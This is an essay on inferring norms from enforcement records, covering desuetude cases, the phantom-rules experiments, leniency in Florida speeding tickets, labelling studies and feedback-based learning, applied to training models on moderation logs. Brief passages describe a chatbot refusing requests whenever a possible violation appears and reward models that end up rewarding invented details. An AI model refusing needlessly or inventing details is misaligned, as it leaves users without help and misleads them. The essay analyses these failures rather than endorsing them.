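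The court found the ethics rule unworkable, and West Virginia had already replaced the code that contained it. But Printz also appeared to have broken a 1923 statute that made it a crime to take money in return for not prosecuting an offence. Neely held that this statute had lapsed where victims, or people acting for them, only wanted their money back. His test has three conditions:

- The statute bans only acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them, and none that are wrong in themselves. Without this condition, neglect could legalise serious harm. Neely imagines an obscure statute against ax murder that no prosecutor has used since the acquittal of Lizzie Borden, who stood trial in the 1890s for killing her father and stepmother. Courts would still enforce it, because people don't need a recent prosecution to know that the act is wrong.
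- People have violated the statute openly, notoriously and pervasively for a long time. This excludes statutes that officials never enforced because hardly anyone broke them, or because people broke them in secret.
- Officials have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it. This excludes mere neglect. Neely quotes the US Supreme Court's phrase "more than prosecutorial paralysis".

The second condition deals with "not seen" and the third with "not worth acting on". None of the three separates "tolerated for now" from "allowed", but Neely didn't need them to, because he was asking whether a defendant had fair notice that the state might prosecute him. Someone who has watched officials tolerate an act for decades lacks that notice, even if the legislature would still like people to refrain. The legislature can also revive a lapsed statute by passing it again. A finding of disuse therefore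 establishes whom it would be unfair to punish, but is weaker evidence of what the lawmakers intend.

In Printz's case, the evidence that the statute was rarely enforced was stronger than the evidence that it was widely broken. The last reported prosecution under the statute was in 1938, and Neely found no successful one for a similar offence anywhere in the United States in the previous 20 years. For widespread violation, he relied on a legal ethics handbook that treated such bargaining as an acceptable strategy. Employers and embezzlers often strike these deals to keep a theft quiet, so prosecutors would seldom hear of them and might have brought few cases even if they were eager to prosecute.

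The court voided only part of the statute. A victim who demands his money back plus another $20,000 for his silence still commits a crime, and so does someone who takes money for not testifying. A model that learns from enforcement should be equally careful about how far it generalizes when a rule isn't enforced. If wardens ignore bicycles, that is only weak evidence that motorbikes are acceptable, even though the same sign covers both.

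### Objections to treating disuse as repeal

Most American courts hold that only a legislature can repeal a law. In 1953 the US Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a Washington, D.C. restaurant that had refused to serve Black customers. The two laws involved had gone unenforced for more than 75 years, and the court acknowledged that reviving forgotten laws can cause hardship. If it had treated disuse as repeal, officials would have ended a ban on racial discrimination by not enforcing it.

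Karsteter, writing for the *University of Cincinnati Law Review*, also argues that repeal is the only lasting remedy. Her main example is abortion. When the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, nearly half of the states still had old bans on the books, and the ruling removed the barrier to enforcing them. Prosecutors had not enforced the bans for half a century because federal constitutional law prevented it, so the lack of enforcement wasn't evidence that state lawmakers had come to accept abortion or that they still wanted the bans. In West Virginia, a trial court blocked the state's ban, which was more than 150 years old, partly on grounds of desuetude.

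The Supreme Court once inferred too much from a lack of enforcement. Connecticut had banned the use of contraceptives since 1879, but in *Poe v. Ullman* (1961) the justices could find only one prosecution, a test case. Justice Frankfurter observed that pharmacies sold contraceptives openly, and that officials would have noticed these sales sooner than a couple's private use. This was a sound argument that officials hadn't simply failed to see violations. A plurality of the court concluded that prosecution was very unlikely and dismissed a challenge to the law. But Connecticut had only tolerated violations, not permitted them, and it later prosecuted people under the law. The court struck the law down in 1965 in *Griswold v. Connecticut*.

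Defenders of desuetude reply that a legislature's failure to repeal a law is weak evidence that it still wants the law. The constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel argued that an unenforced law provokes too little opposition to move a legislature to act. Guido Calabresi added that statutes are so hard to revise that Americans live under some that could not pass today. If lawmakers rarely revisit old statutes, unwanted laws are about as likely to survive as wanted ones, and an observer can infer little from a law's survival about what lawmakers want now. Both scholars thought courts should treat disuse as a reason to make the legislature reconsider a law. A forum's developer can get a new decision more easily by asking the founders whether they still want the rule.

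Johnson offers a different test, in two steps. First, the defendant must show that for some material period people openly broke the law and officials did not meaningfully enforce it. The period can be short if customs have changed quickly. A prosecution counts as meaningful enforcement only if it was not a pretext. Charges that prosecutors add as a backup in a more serious case don't count, and neither do searches that police justify by citing the law. Second, the state must show that it has a substantial interest in preventing the harm the law addresses, and that the law directly advances that interest.

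Johnson expects a ban on fornication to fail. A state could cite its interest in reducing sexually transmitted disease, but would struggle to prove that the ban reduces it. The laws against discrimination in Washington restaurants would survive, even though they went unused for a long time. He considers low-level marijuana bans a borderline case.

The second step is to decide whether a rule is still worth having, which is a separate question from what its makers intended. The first step is more useful for learning a norm, because it recognizes that a rule can have many recorded sanctions but little real enforcement. In 2019, US police made 500,395 arrests for marijuana possession, slightly more than for all violent crimes combined, but Johnson would not count an arrest without a prosecution as meaningful enforcement. The first step is difficult to apply because someone must already have worked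 out which sanctions were pretexts.

### Phantom rules and the Sharing Game

In 2018 a New Jersey police officer stopped a Black cyclist he thought was acting suspiciously, and justified the stop with a century-old law requiring bells on bicycles. In *Doesn't everybody jaywalk?*, Wylie and Gantman (2023) use the term *phantom rules* for written rules like this one, which people often break and officials rarely enforce. They argue that people tend to invoke phantom rules when they already want to punish someone for something else, and they tested this in six experiments with 1,440 participants in total.

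The first was an online economic game called the Sharing Game. An Allocator divides 5 points, worth 5 cents each, between himself and a Receiver in each of five rounds. An Observer watches and then declares the whole game valid or invalid. All 409 participants in the analysis were Observers. The other two players were computer programs that the participants believed were real people.

The game had three written rules: no offers of 0 or 5 points, no fractions of a point, and no offers that took longer than 30 seconds. The researchers told Observers how often earlier Observers had enforced each rule, and that those Observers had let games with fractional offers stand. All players would receive three times their points if the Observer declared the game valid. If the Observer enforced a rule instead, the Allocator would get nothing, and the Observer and the Receiver would lose the multiplier.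 In the instructions, the researchers asked Observers to judge whether the Allocator had followed the written rules, but left enforcement to their discretion.

Each Observer saw one of two Allocators, chosen at random. The selfish one kept an average of 3.9 of the 5 points, and the "fair" one kept 1.3. Both broke the rule against fractions once, in the third round. No rule mentioned selfishness, but Observers were more likely to invalidate the selfish Allocator's game. The odds that they would validate it were 0.58 times the odds for the fair Allocator's game. If 60% had validated the fair Allocator's game, for instance, about 47% would have validated the selfish one's.

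The random assignment makes it clear that the Allocator's generosity affected enforcement, but the direction of the effect is less clear. An Allocator who keeps only 1.3 out of 5 points is generous rather than merely fair. Observers may have punished the selfish player on a pretext, spared the generous one out of gratitude or admiration, or both. A third Allocator who split the points evenly would have helped to separate these explanations.

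In the later experiments, people judged stories about US laws. In one, with 207 participants, a man called Dylan smokes marijuana on a park bench. Some participants read that he had first politely asked a stranger for the time, and others that he had tried to provoke the stranger. The estimated probability that a participant wanted the police to approach Dylan was 44% in the polite version and 60% in the provocative one. Participants also rated the marijuana use itself as morally worse in the provocative version.

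Wylie and Gantman expected this effect to be specific to phantom rules, so they repeated the experiment with 310 people and added more serious crimes, such as using cocaine. Provocation made breaking a phantom rule seem more immoral, but it did not do so for serious crimes. Its effect on how much punishment people thought an act deserved did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two kinds of law. Ratings for the serious crimes were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for provocation to raise them.

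Another, more practical explanation for Dylan's treatment is that someone who provokes strangers may be more likely to cause trouble later, which a police officer might reasonably take into account. In the last experiment, Dylan provoked the stranger in both versions, but in one a bystander then criticised him and he looked remorseful. Participants who read that version were slightly less keen on punishing the marijuana use. This fits the idea that the reprimand had satisfied their wish to punish him. However, remorse also makes a person seem less likely to offend again, and the bystander's criticism came after both acts, so participants could have taken it to cover the marijuana as well.

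A later review, *Cooperation, domination* (Wylie and Gantman, 2024), suggests why people might prefer to punish the violation of a written rule. Confronting a stranger about bad manners is awkward and risky, whereas someone who can cite a law has a ready justification and can leave the punishment to officials. The Sharing Game cannot test this preference because Observers had no other way to punish the Allocator.

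### Comparisons that expose a pretext

Suppose a developer trains a model on records from the Sharing Game to learn what its rules require. Every game contains a fractional offer, so the model cannot learn anything from that feature. It will learn that Allocators who keep a lot tend to have their games invalidated, and it may flag a selfish Allocator who has broken no rule. If the records leave out how much each Allocator kept, the model will instead mistakenly treat fractional offers as a violation that Observers punish more or less at random.

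To find out what the Observers were doing, the developer would need games without fractional offers too.

| Game | Observers enforce the written rule for its own sake | Observers treat selfishness as a violation | Observers use the rule as a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, one fractional offer | Sometimes invalid | Often invalid | Often invalid |
| Generous, one fractional offer | Invalid equally often | Rarely invalid | Rarely invalid |
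| Selfish, whole points only | Rarely invalid | Often invalid | Rarely invalid |
| Generous, whole points only | Rarely invalid | Rarely invalid | Rarely invalid |

Wylie and Gantman's experiment covers the top two rows. It shows that Observers were not simply enforcing the written rule. Distinguishing the last two columns would require selfish games with whole-number offers, because a pretext works only when there is a violation to cite.

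Ordinary records allow the same comparison. Suppose 200 cyclists ride through the park, all equally carefully. Of these, 190 say nothing to the wardens, and none is fined. The other ten swear at a warden, and four of them are fined for bringing in a vehicle. Overall, wardens fine 2% of cyclists, which looks like lax enforcement of a rule against bicycles. But they fine 40% of the cyclists who swear and none of the others. If ten pedestrians also swear at the wardens and none is fined, then wardens fine only people who both cycle and swear. This inference depends on the cyclists being equally careful, because if those who swore had also ridden dangerously, the wardens might have been enforcing the sign for its intended purpose.

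The four fines suggest that the wardens think the wording of the sign covers bicycles, or at least that they can get away with saying so. They are poor evidence that the park's managers want polite cyclists kept out. The fines may also point to an unwritten norm. In the Sharing Game, many people who had never met the Allocator reacted to the same conduct, which suggests a shared dislike of selfishness. A pretextual removal on the forum, however, may reflect only one moderator's grudge. To check, the developer can hide the authors' names and ask other moderators to judge the same posts. If the removals reflect a shared norm about the conduct rather than a grudge, these moderators should tend to remove the posts too.

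These comparisons depend on the log recording what prompted the enforcer to act. Logs rarely record that a cyclist swore, for example, so a model may instead attribute the fines to something correlated with them, such as the neighbourhood a rider comes from. Johnson warns that dead crimes worsen racial bias in policing by giving officers more discretion over whom to stop, and a model trained on such stops could learn that bias.

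### When the silence comes from a teacher

A trainer may praise a dog for sitting on Monday and say nothing when it sits on Friday, although sitting is just as welcome. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier researchers had seen people gradually give less feedback as a learner improved. Tiredness could explain this, so MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on what the learner did before.

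Online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog either walked straight through the green squares, avoided them by a roundabout route, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, with labels that ranged from an electric shock to treats. On the first step of the third round, ratings averaged +9.8 for dogs that had previously crossed the green squares, −10.8 for dogs that had taken the best route, and −18.3 for dogs that had taken the roundabout route all along. The workers may have rated this last group lowest because they expected those dogs to have improved by then.

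MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with a quantity called the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation. Feedback that follows the advantage shows whether an action was better or worse than the learner's usual behaviour.

The bicycle forum's founders might train a model to handle spam. Removing a spam post with an explanation is worth 10, removing it without one is worth 5, and leaving it up is worth 0. At first the model takes the best action, removal with an explanation, 20% of the time and leaves spam up 80% of the time, so V is 2. The best action then earns a score of 8, and removal without an explanation, which is rare, earns 3. Later the model takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise leaves spam up, so V is 9. The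 best action now earns only 1, and removal without an explanation earns −4. Once the model always takes the best action, the founders' feedback drops to zero.

A learner that takes each score as a fixed rating of the action can unlearn what it was taught. If it averages one early score of 8 for the best action with nine later silences, which it counts as zeros, that action's rating falls to 0.8. Removal without explanation, which earned a 3 early on and which the learner hasn't tried since, now has the higher rating, so the learner switches to it. In a case study with a robot, MacGlashan and colleagues describe how this can happen with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that assumes feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current behaviour. Their algorithm, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, so silence leaves the learner's behaviour unchanged.

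Trainers also differ in which actions they leave without feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which some trainers mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored incorrect ones, while others concentrated on punishing mistakes. Suppose a trainer of the first kind stays silent after 20% of correct actions and 95% of incorrect ones. If an action had a 50% chance of being correct, silence lowers that chance to about 17%. If the trainer instead stays silent after 95% of correct actions and 20% of incorrect ones, silence raises it to about 83%.

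In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers told some trainers that the learner would take their silence as approval, and told others that it would take it as disapproval. The learner performed well only if it interpreted silence the way its trainers had been told it would. The forum's founders could likewise agree in advance on what their silence will mean, and the developer could record which version of the model each piece of feedback was about. Even then, founders who go quiet in the fourth week may be satisfied or may have stopped reading the model's decisions. The developer can find out by slipping in a few deliberate mistakes and counting how many the founders catch.

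## Leniency toward people who break a rule

*Leniency* occurs when an enforcer sees conduct and considers it a violation, but withholds or reduces the sanction. For example, a moderator on the bicycle forum finds a joke about the rider's diet in a thread about squeaking brakes. She considers it off-topic but leaves it up after noticing that its author joined the day before. Unlike the neglect that produces phantom rules, leniency can occur under a rule that moderators enforce against other people every day.

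The joke would have survived by oversight if the moderator had never opened the thread, and by permission if she had thought the rule allowed jokes. The log would show "kept" in either case, just as it does when she is lenient, but her other behaviour would differ. A lenient moderator might send the newcomer a private warning, and she would probably remove his fifth joke. If he had asked before posting the first one, she would have said no. A moderator who thinks jokes are fine would have said yes and would have no reason to warn him. Leniency doesn't require kindness. A moderator who recognises a violation but leaves it up to avoid an argument is also being lenient.

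### Conduct rules and decision rules

The lenient moderator seems to have two rules in mind, a rule for members against joking and a rule for herself to go easy on newcomers. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, applies this distinction to criminal law. A *conduct rule* governs how the public acts, and a *decision rule* governs how officials respond to that conduct. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who observed that "Let no man steal" and an order to judges to hang convicted thieves are two laws requiring different acts from different people.

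Bentham also thought that the order to the judges implies the ban, since anyone who learns that judges hang thieves will understand that stealing is forbidden. If that always held, one could infer the conduct rules from the decision rules. Dan-Cohen denies that it always holds. A judge who sentences a thief is not obeying the ban on stealing, which only concerns taking things. The judge needs a separate instruction, and lawmakers may have good reasons to make it milder than the ban.

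Dan-Cohen distinguishes conduct rules from decision rules by imagining a world in which the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms. Lawmakers send conduct rules to the public's room and decision rules to the officials' room, so neither group hears the other's rules. He calls this *acoustic separation*. We can classify a real rule by asking which room lawmakers would have sent it to.

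His main example is duress, the defence of someone who commits a crime because another person threatened him. Some lawyers have opposed the defence because they think the law should be firmest when the temptation to commit a crime is strongest. Others reply that it is unfair to punish people for giving in to pressure that might have broken the judge too. With soundproof rooms, lawmakers don't have to choose. They tell the public only that the law forbids the crime, and they tell judges not to punish anyone who committed it under duress. People who face threats then have every reason to resist, and those who give in go unpunished.

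Suppose someone outside both rooms reads the court records and sees that judges never punish people who steal under threat. The reader might conclude that lawmakers don't mind such thefts, when lawmakers want people to refrain from them as much as from any others. In a footnote, Dan-Cohen raises the related problem that the public might be able to guess the decision rules from the pattern of outcomes. A developer who trains a model on enforcement records is making that guess systematically, and can easily mistake the result for a conduct rule.

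So a model that judges other people and a model that acts may need to learn different things from the same record. Suppose the forum's founders want one model to moderate and another to answer repair questions. Moderators have read 100 jokes by newcomers, recognised all of them as off-topic, and left 90 up. If the founders approve of this leniency, the moderating model should learn to show it too, while the answering model should learn that all 100 jokes were violations. If the answering model's developer instead trains it to avoid posts that moderators remove, it will learn that a new account like its own can post jokes with little risk of removal.

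Reward models blur the distinction between excusing a violation and permitting it, because developers train them on people's judgments and then use them to train chatbots. Suppose annotators comparing two answers choose the more helpful one despite a small invented detail. They meant only to judge which answer was better overall, but the answer gets a high score, and training a chatbot on such scores does little to discourage it from inventing details. A developer could separate the two judgments by also asking annotators whether each answer broke the rule against inventing details.

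Dan-Cohen's soundproof rooms don't help a developer who has only the log, because he says that sorting a rule into one room or the other depends on the values and policies that the interpreter ascribes to the legal system. Someone has to know, or assume, that the founders want newcomers to refrain from joking before the 90 spared jokes can count as leniency.

### When people find out about the leniency

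In *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, a reply to Dan-Cohen, Singer (1986) objects that real people do hear about leniency and adjust to it. He argues that once a court publishes a decision to excuse some class of offenders, the public also learns from it how to act. Some people will falsely claim duress, and others who really are threatened will give in sooner than they would if they expected punishment.

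Singer also thinks separating the messages is unjust and more typical of a totalitarian state than of American law. He cites a Soviet law against "parasitism", which was vague enough to deter people from acts that might have been lawful, while some of the court decisions showing what it covered remained unpublished.

He also questions whether duress involves leniency at all. Early common-law writers held that a person acting under a threat lacked the guilty mind that a crime requires. On their view, a judge who acquits such a person is simply applying the definition of the offence. A record of acquittals fits this account as well as Dan-Cohen's.

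Dan-Cohen describes only partial acoustic separation in real societies, in which some messages are more likely to reach officials than the public, and he says that he is interpreting this practice without endorsing it. Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser (2020) offer a mathematical model of a population in which some people work out how much effort the authorities really put into enforcement, while others misjudge it. When most people misjudge it, the authorities settle on a low level of enforcement that these people overestimate, and the better-informed minority commits more offences.

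On the forum, members who learn that moderators spare newcomers may open new accounts to post jokes. The log will contain more jokes from new accounts, and a developer could mistake this for growing acceptance of jokes. Automation would make the leniency easier to discover. Members may take months to notice the habits of six volunteer moderators, but if a model spares every account less than a week old, anyone can find the cutoff in an afternoon by testing it.

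Over time, members may start to treat a newcomer's first joke as acceptable, which would change the norm they actually use. The intended norm changes only if the founders accept this. When members rely on leniency, they show what they expect the moderators to do, and the founders may be unhappy about it.

### Speeding tickets in Florida

Leniency often leaves no record, but speeding tickets in Florida show that officers reduce many penalties. In *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, Goncalves and Mello (2025) examined about 1.7 million tickets that 1,960 Florida Highway Patrol officers wrote between 2007 and 2016. The fine rises in steps with the driver's speed, and going from 9 to 10 miles per hour over the limit adds $75. Nearly a third of the patrol's speeding tickets are for exactly 9 mph over, while less than 1% are for 8 or 10.

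Economists call such a pile-up just below a threshold *bunching*. Here it suggests that officers stop people for driving faster but write down 9 over. Drivers could produce the same pattern by holding their speed at 9 over, but then every officer would write many tickets for 9 over, and about a quarter of the officers almost never do.

These strict officers make it possible to estimate how often the others give discounts. Goncalves and Mello (2018), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, an earlier working paper, assume that strict officers write down the speeds they observe. Let F(k) be the share of ticketed drivers who were going k mph over the limit, and P(k) the chance that a lenient officer reduces such a ticket to 9. For any speed above 9,

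share of lenient officers' tickets written for k = F(k) × (1 − P(k))

F(k) comes from the strict officers' tickets. For example, if 8% of their tickets are for 15 over the limit, and only 4% of the lenient officers' tickets are, then the lenient officers reduce half of the tickets at that speed to 9 over.

This works only if strict and lenient officers ticket similar drivers. Officers aren't assigned to drivers at random, so Goncalves and Mello compare officers who worked in the same county and month and on the same kind of shift. Within those groups, strict officers wrote about as many tickets as lenient ones, and their drivers had similar records of past offences. The data don't include drivers who got off with a warning, so they show partial discounts but not complete forgiveness.

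Officers who often write tickets for 9 mph over the limit in one year or county also tend to do so in others. But they don't extend this leniency equally. *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (Goncalves and Mello, Econofact, 2021) reports that 34% of white drivers' tickets were for 9 mph over, compared with 25% of Black and Hispanic drivers' tickets.

Differences in speed explain only a little of this. Judging by the strict officers' tickets, minority drivers were going about 1.5 mph faster than white drivers on average, and the difference shrinks to about 0.4 mph after adjusting for county and driver characteristics. In the 2018 paper, lenient officers gave the discount to about 45% of drivers overall, and were about 6 percentage points more likely to give it to white drivers than to comparable minority drivers. In the version published in the *American Economic Review*,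 Goncalves and Mello (2021) estimate that 42% of officers discriminate.

Minority drivers are also less likely to meet an officer who gives discounts to anyone, because the strictest officers disproportionately patrol counties with many minority drivers. In simulations, moving lenient officers to those counties nearly eliminated the overall gap, whereas firing the most biased officers barely reduced it. In the American Economic Association interview *More than a few bad apples* (2021), Mello explained that firing has little effect because very biased officers also tend to be very lenient, so minority drivers lose the discounts those officers give them.

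### Why officers give discounts, and what follows

Goncalves and Mello think that officers give discounts mainly because they dislike going to traffic court. Officers are expected to attend the hearing when a driver contests a ticket, and drivers who receive the full fine, which is about $125 higher on average, are 11 percentage points more likely to contest it, up from 26%. Officers also seem to care about fairness. In an earlier study they review, researchers asked officers to explain their decisions in 151 traffic stops. Nobody mentioned deterrence, and officers instead gave reasons like "citizen should have known better".

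Charging a driver the full fine instead of a discounted one lowers the chance of another traffic offence in the following year by about 1.6 percentage points. Goncalves and Mello can estimate this because the size of the fine depends partly on which officer stops the driver. This lets them compare otherwise similar drivers, much as the forum's developer could compare jokes sent to Ana and to Ben. The result supports Singer's view that leniency changes conduct, but only for people who have experienced it. Goncalves and Mello cannot measure whether other drivers speed more after hearing that officers give discounts. Drivers who pay less may also reoffend because a smaller fine deters them less, without having learned anything about the officers' habits.

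Officers tend to reduce fines for drivers who are less likely to offend again. Goncalves and Mello estimate that about 33% of drivers who get a discount reoffend within a year, and that 37% of the others would have done so with the same discount. But a full fine also seems to have more effect on the drivers who get discounts. It would lower their reoffending rate by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the others. This difference is less certain, and it is not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. Goncalves and Mello estimate that full fines for everyone would reduce overall reoffending by about 2%.

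The patrol's handbook tells officers to take whatever action they consider necessary for road safety, and their training manuals forbid them to consider race. The patrol's intended decision rule therefore allows discretion, but not discounts based on race, and probably not ones meant to save the officer a day in court. A model that judges drivers by reproducing the tickets would learn all of these habits together. As with conduct rules, what officials do can differ from what those in charge want them to do.

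### What a model would learn from the tickets

If a developer trained a model on Florida's tickets and treated the written speeds as measurements, the model would estimate that about a third of ticketed drivers were going exactly 9 mph over the limit and hardly any were going 10 over. Goncalves and Mello estimate that only 0.5% of the drivers in their sample were really going 9 over, so only about one in 70 of the tickets for 9 over records the driver's true speed.

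The model would also underestimate speeds in general. Drivers who paid the full fine, about 66% of the sample, averaged 19.1 mph over the limit. Goncalves and Mello estimate that drivers who got the discount averaged 18.2 mph over, although their tickets recorded 9. The average speed recorded on the tickets is therefore about 15.6 mph over the limit, while the average true speed is about 18.8 mph over.

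A naive model would give a worse answer if the developer asked which speeds the police object to. Tickets for 9 over the limit are very common and tickets for 10 over are rare, so the model would mistake the officers' leniency for special strictness about 9 and advise a driver going 9 over to speed up slightly.

Finally, the model would be wrong about some drivers. Suppose that everyone drove at 18 mph over the limit, and that officers reduced 34% of white drivers' tickets and 25% of minority drivers' tickets to 9 over. The average written speed would be 14.9 over for white drivers and 15.8 over for minority drivers. The model would estimate that minority drivers go almost 1 mph faster, even though everyone drove at the same speed. An insurer that used the model to set prices would charge minority drivers more because officers had been less lenient toward them.

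More tickets wouldn't correct these errors, but knowing which officer wrote each one would help. A developer could then find the strict officers and use their tickets to estimate the true speeds, as Goncalves and Mello did. A forum could do something similar if it recorded which moderator handled each post and some moderators never spared anyone.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

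Florida's officers knew the drivers were speeding. In other cases, people give a milder answer without acknowledging a violation, so it's less clear whether they are being lenient. In experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues, for example, workers who judged whether an item broke a rule reported fewer violations than workers who marked which features it had without seeing the rule.

The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and wrote four fictional codes with three banned features each:

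- A dress code banned high skin exposure, text or images on clothing, and short shorts or skirts.
- A school meal policy banned meals with a lot of sugar, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables.
- An apartment building's pet code banned dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.
- A forum policy banned threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about personal characteristics such as race or religion.

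The size of the effect varied a lot between codes, each of which came with 2,000 pictures or texts. The difference between the two groups' answers was statistically significant for 3.5% of the forum comments and 37.8% of the meals, including 63% of those that people found hard to classify. The researchers had picked items that arguably had at least one banned feature, so the differences may be smaller among ordinary posts or meals.

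Models trained on the factual labels are harsher because the labels contain more violations. Counting a violation whenever any one feature is ticked can also magnify small differences. If 20% of workers tick each of three features, and the ticks are independent, about 49% will tick at least one. If 15% tick each feature, about 39% will, so a 5-point difference per feature becomes a difference of about 10 points in the rate of violations.

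Balagopalan and colleagues tested the models against people's direct judgments about the rules. They found that training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

Workers may have given milder answers out of leniency, meaning that they saw a dog was large, knew that the code banned large dogs, and let it stay anyway. The results don't fit this explanation very well. Workers who judged violations also marked which features were present, and they marked 11 of the 12 features less often than the other group did. A lenient worker should have marked "large" and then let the dog stay. However, the questionnaire asked for the features as reasons for the verdict, so a worker who wanted to let a dog stay may have left "large" blank to be consistent. The verdicts were about the same when workers assessed the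 features first, which is evidence against this possibility.

Another possibility is that the workers who saw the rule understood it better. In a pet code, "large" may mean too large for an apartment, and a Labrador might be large in general but not in that sense. The researchers tested this by telling a third group of workers the purpose of the task, such as finding dogs that would suit small indoor spaces. These workers still answered differently from those who judged violations. This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because a phrase about the purpose conveys less than the whole rule.

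Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the item the benefit of the doubt, because wrongly accusing someone seems worse than misdescribing a picture. Simple decision theory shows how this would work. Suppose a worker thinks that a dog is large with probability p. To keep the expected cost of errors as low as possible, she should declare a violation only if

p > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

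If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and a worker who is 60% sure that the dog is large will say so. If a false accusation is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the same worker will find no violation. Her beliefs about the dog and the rule are the same in both cases, and she isn't excusing a dog that she believes breaks the rule.

This explanation seems the most plausible of the three, although the experiments didn't measure how serious workers thought each error was. If it is right, the milder labels partly reflect a standard of proof, which belongs with the decision rules. A model that moderates a forum should learn that standard, so it should train on direct judgments about violations. For a model that writes comments, the factual labels may be the better guide, because if there is a 60% chance that people would find a phrase obscene, the model can usually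 choose another with little loss. This reasoning doesn't extend to a chatbot that refuses a user's request whenever it detects a possible violation, because refusing also has a downside for the user.

### From "spared" to "allowed"

A developer might still argue that if enforcers consistently spare some kind of case, the norm doesn't cover it. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Enforcers saw these cases and imposed no sanction.
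2. Enforcers sanction every case that they see and believe the norm covers.
3. Therefore, enforcers believe that the norm doesn't cover these cases.
4. What enforcers believe about the norm is correct.
5. Therefore, the norm doesn't cover these cases.

The claim that enforcers saw the cases needs evidence, such as a record of which threads moderators opened. The claim that they imposed no sanction can also be misleading. Florida's officers saw the drivers and gave them reduced fines. A model that counts those fines as no sanction would leave out the officers' statement that the driver was speeding.

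Leniency contradicts the claim that enforcers sanction everything they believe the norm covers. In Florida, that claim would have absurd results. A driver going 18 mph over the limit would be violating the norm if a strict officer stopped him but committing only a minor violation if a lenient officer did. The norm would also be looser for white drivers than for Black and Hispanic drivers, which the patrol's training manuals rule out.

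It is more defensible to claim only that enforcers sanction *most* of the violations they see. The strength of the evidence from an unpunished act then depends on who committed it. Suppose that, among the posts they read, moderators remove 5% of acceptable posts by mistake. If they remove 90% of violations by regular members, leaving up ten jokes by regulars is overwhelming evidence that the norm allows jokes. If they remove only 10% of violations by newcomers, leaving up ten jokes by newcomers raises the odds that jokes are allowed by a factor of only about 1.7. A developer should therefore look first at how enforcers treat people toward whom they have no reason to be lenient.

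Enforcers can be wrong about the norm even when they aren't being lenient. A moderator may sincerely but mistakenly think that the founders like jokes. The workers in the labelling experiments support the argument better because they said outright that there was no violation, so nobody has to infer their opinion from a missing sanction. But the codes they applied were fictional, so no founders could confirm or correct their reading.

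Sometimes enforcers spare people because the norm has an exception. Criminal lawyers often distinguish a justification, which means the person did the right thing, from an excuse, which means the person did the wrong thing but doesn't deserve punishment. Dan-Cohen notes that they commonly treat duress as an excuse and necessity, in which someone breaks a law to prevent a greater harm, as a justification. Suppose an officer tears up two speeding tickets, one for a driver who was rushing an injured child to hospital and one for a driver who was upset about losing his job. The developer could ask the officer whether he would want the next driver in each situation to speed as well. If he says yes about the injured child and no about the lost job, he has recognised an exception in the first case and shown leniency in the second.

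## Discretion where principles conflict or give no answer

A Florida officer who writes down 9 mph over the limit instead of 18 knows what the rule requires and chooses how strictly to enforce it. Enforcers face a different choice when the rule doesn't settle the case. Suppose a member of the bicycle forum writes that somebody has stolen her bicycle, and another member replies with a joke that cheers her up but pushes the useful advice down the page. The founders want threads to be useful, and they also want members to look after each other. A moderator first has to decide whether the joke is a violation, so keeping it isn't the same as letting a known violation go.

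The moderator is using *discretion over content*, meaning her choice fills in what the norm requires, while the officer is using *discretion over action*. An order to punish every violation in full would remove the officer's discretion but not the moderator's, since she would still have to decide whether the joke was a violation.

### Hart and Dworkin on hard cases

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used the example of a sign that bans vehicles from a park. The ban clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover roller skates. Hart thought that existing law does not determine the answer in such cases, so a judge has to choose and thereby makes new law, as a legislature would on a larger scale.

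This doesn't mean judges can choose as they please. Hart discussed discretion in a 1956 lecture at Harvard, published in 2013 as *Discretion*. *H.L.A. Hart’s Lost Essay* explains that he placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a rule with a definite answer, and thought it required reasons. Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, identifies two main types in Hart's account, express and tacit. A labelling guideline that tells annotators to pick "the better answer" gives them express discretion, while "Stay on topic" gives them tacit discretion because somebody has to decide what counts as the topic.

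Ronald Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, replied that the law contains principles as well as rules. A rule either applies or doesn't, but a principle has weight, so it can lose to another principle in one case and still count in the next. Dworkin's best-known example is an 1889 New York case about a man who had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the will. The statutes, read literally, gave him the property, but the court refused to let him have it, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law, so the judges were applying the law rather than making it.

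Dworkin also accused Hart of confusing different meanings of "discretion". A sergeant who must pick the five most experienced soldiers needs judgment, while a sergeant who may pick any five has no standard to follow. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on the debate, someone who needs judgment in Dworkin's sense cannot also be free of standards, since there must be a standard to apply. The accusation seems partly unfair when applied to Hart's 1956 lecture, in which he accepted that standards guide judges and denied only that they always determine the result. Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected Dworkin's division between rules and principles altogether.

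Dworkin also objected that if judges make law, the losing side suffers for breaking a rule that did not exist when it acted. *Dworkin on Hart*, a set of Pomona College course notes, suggests that his own theory may have the same problem, because his judges weigh a shifting collection of principles in ways the loser could hardly have predicted.

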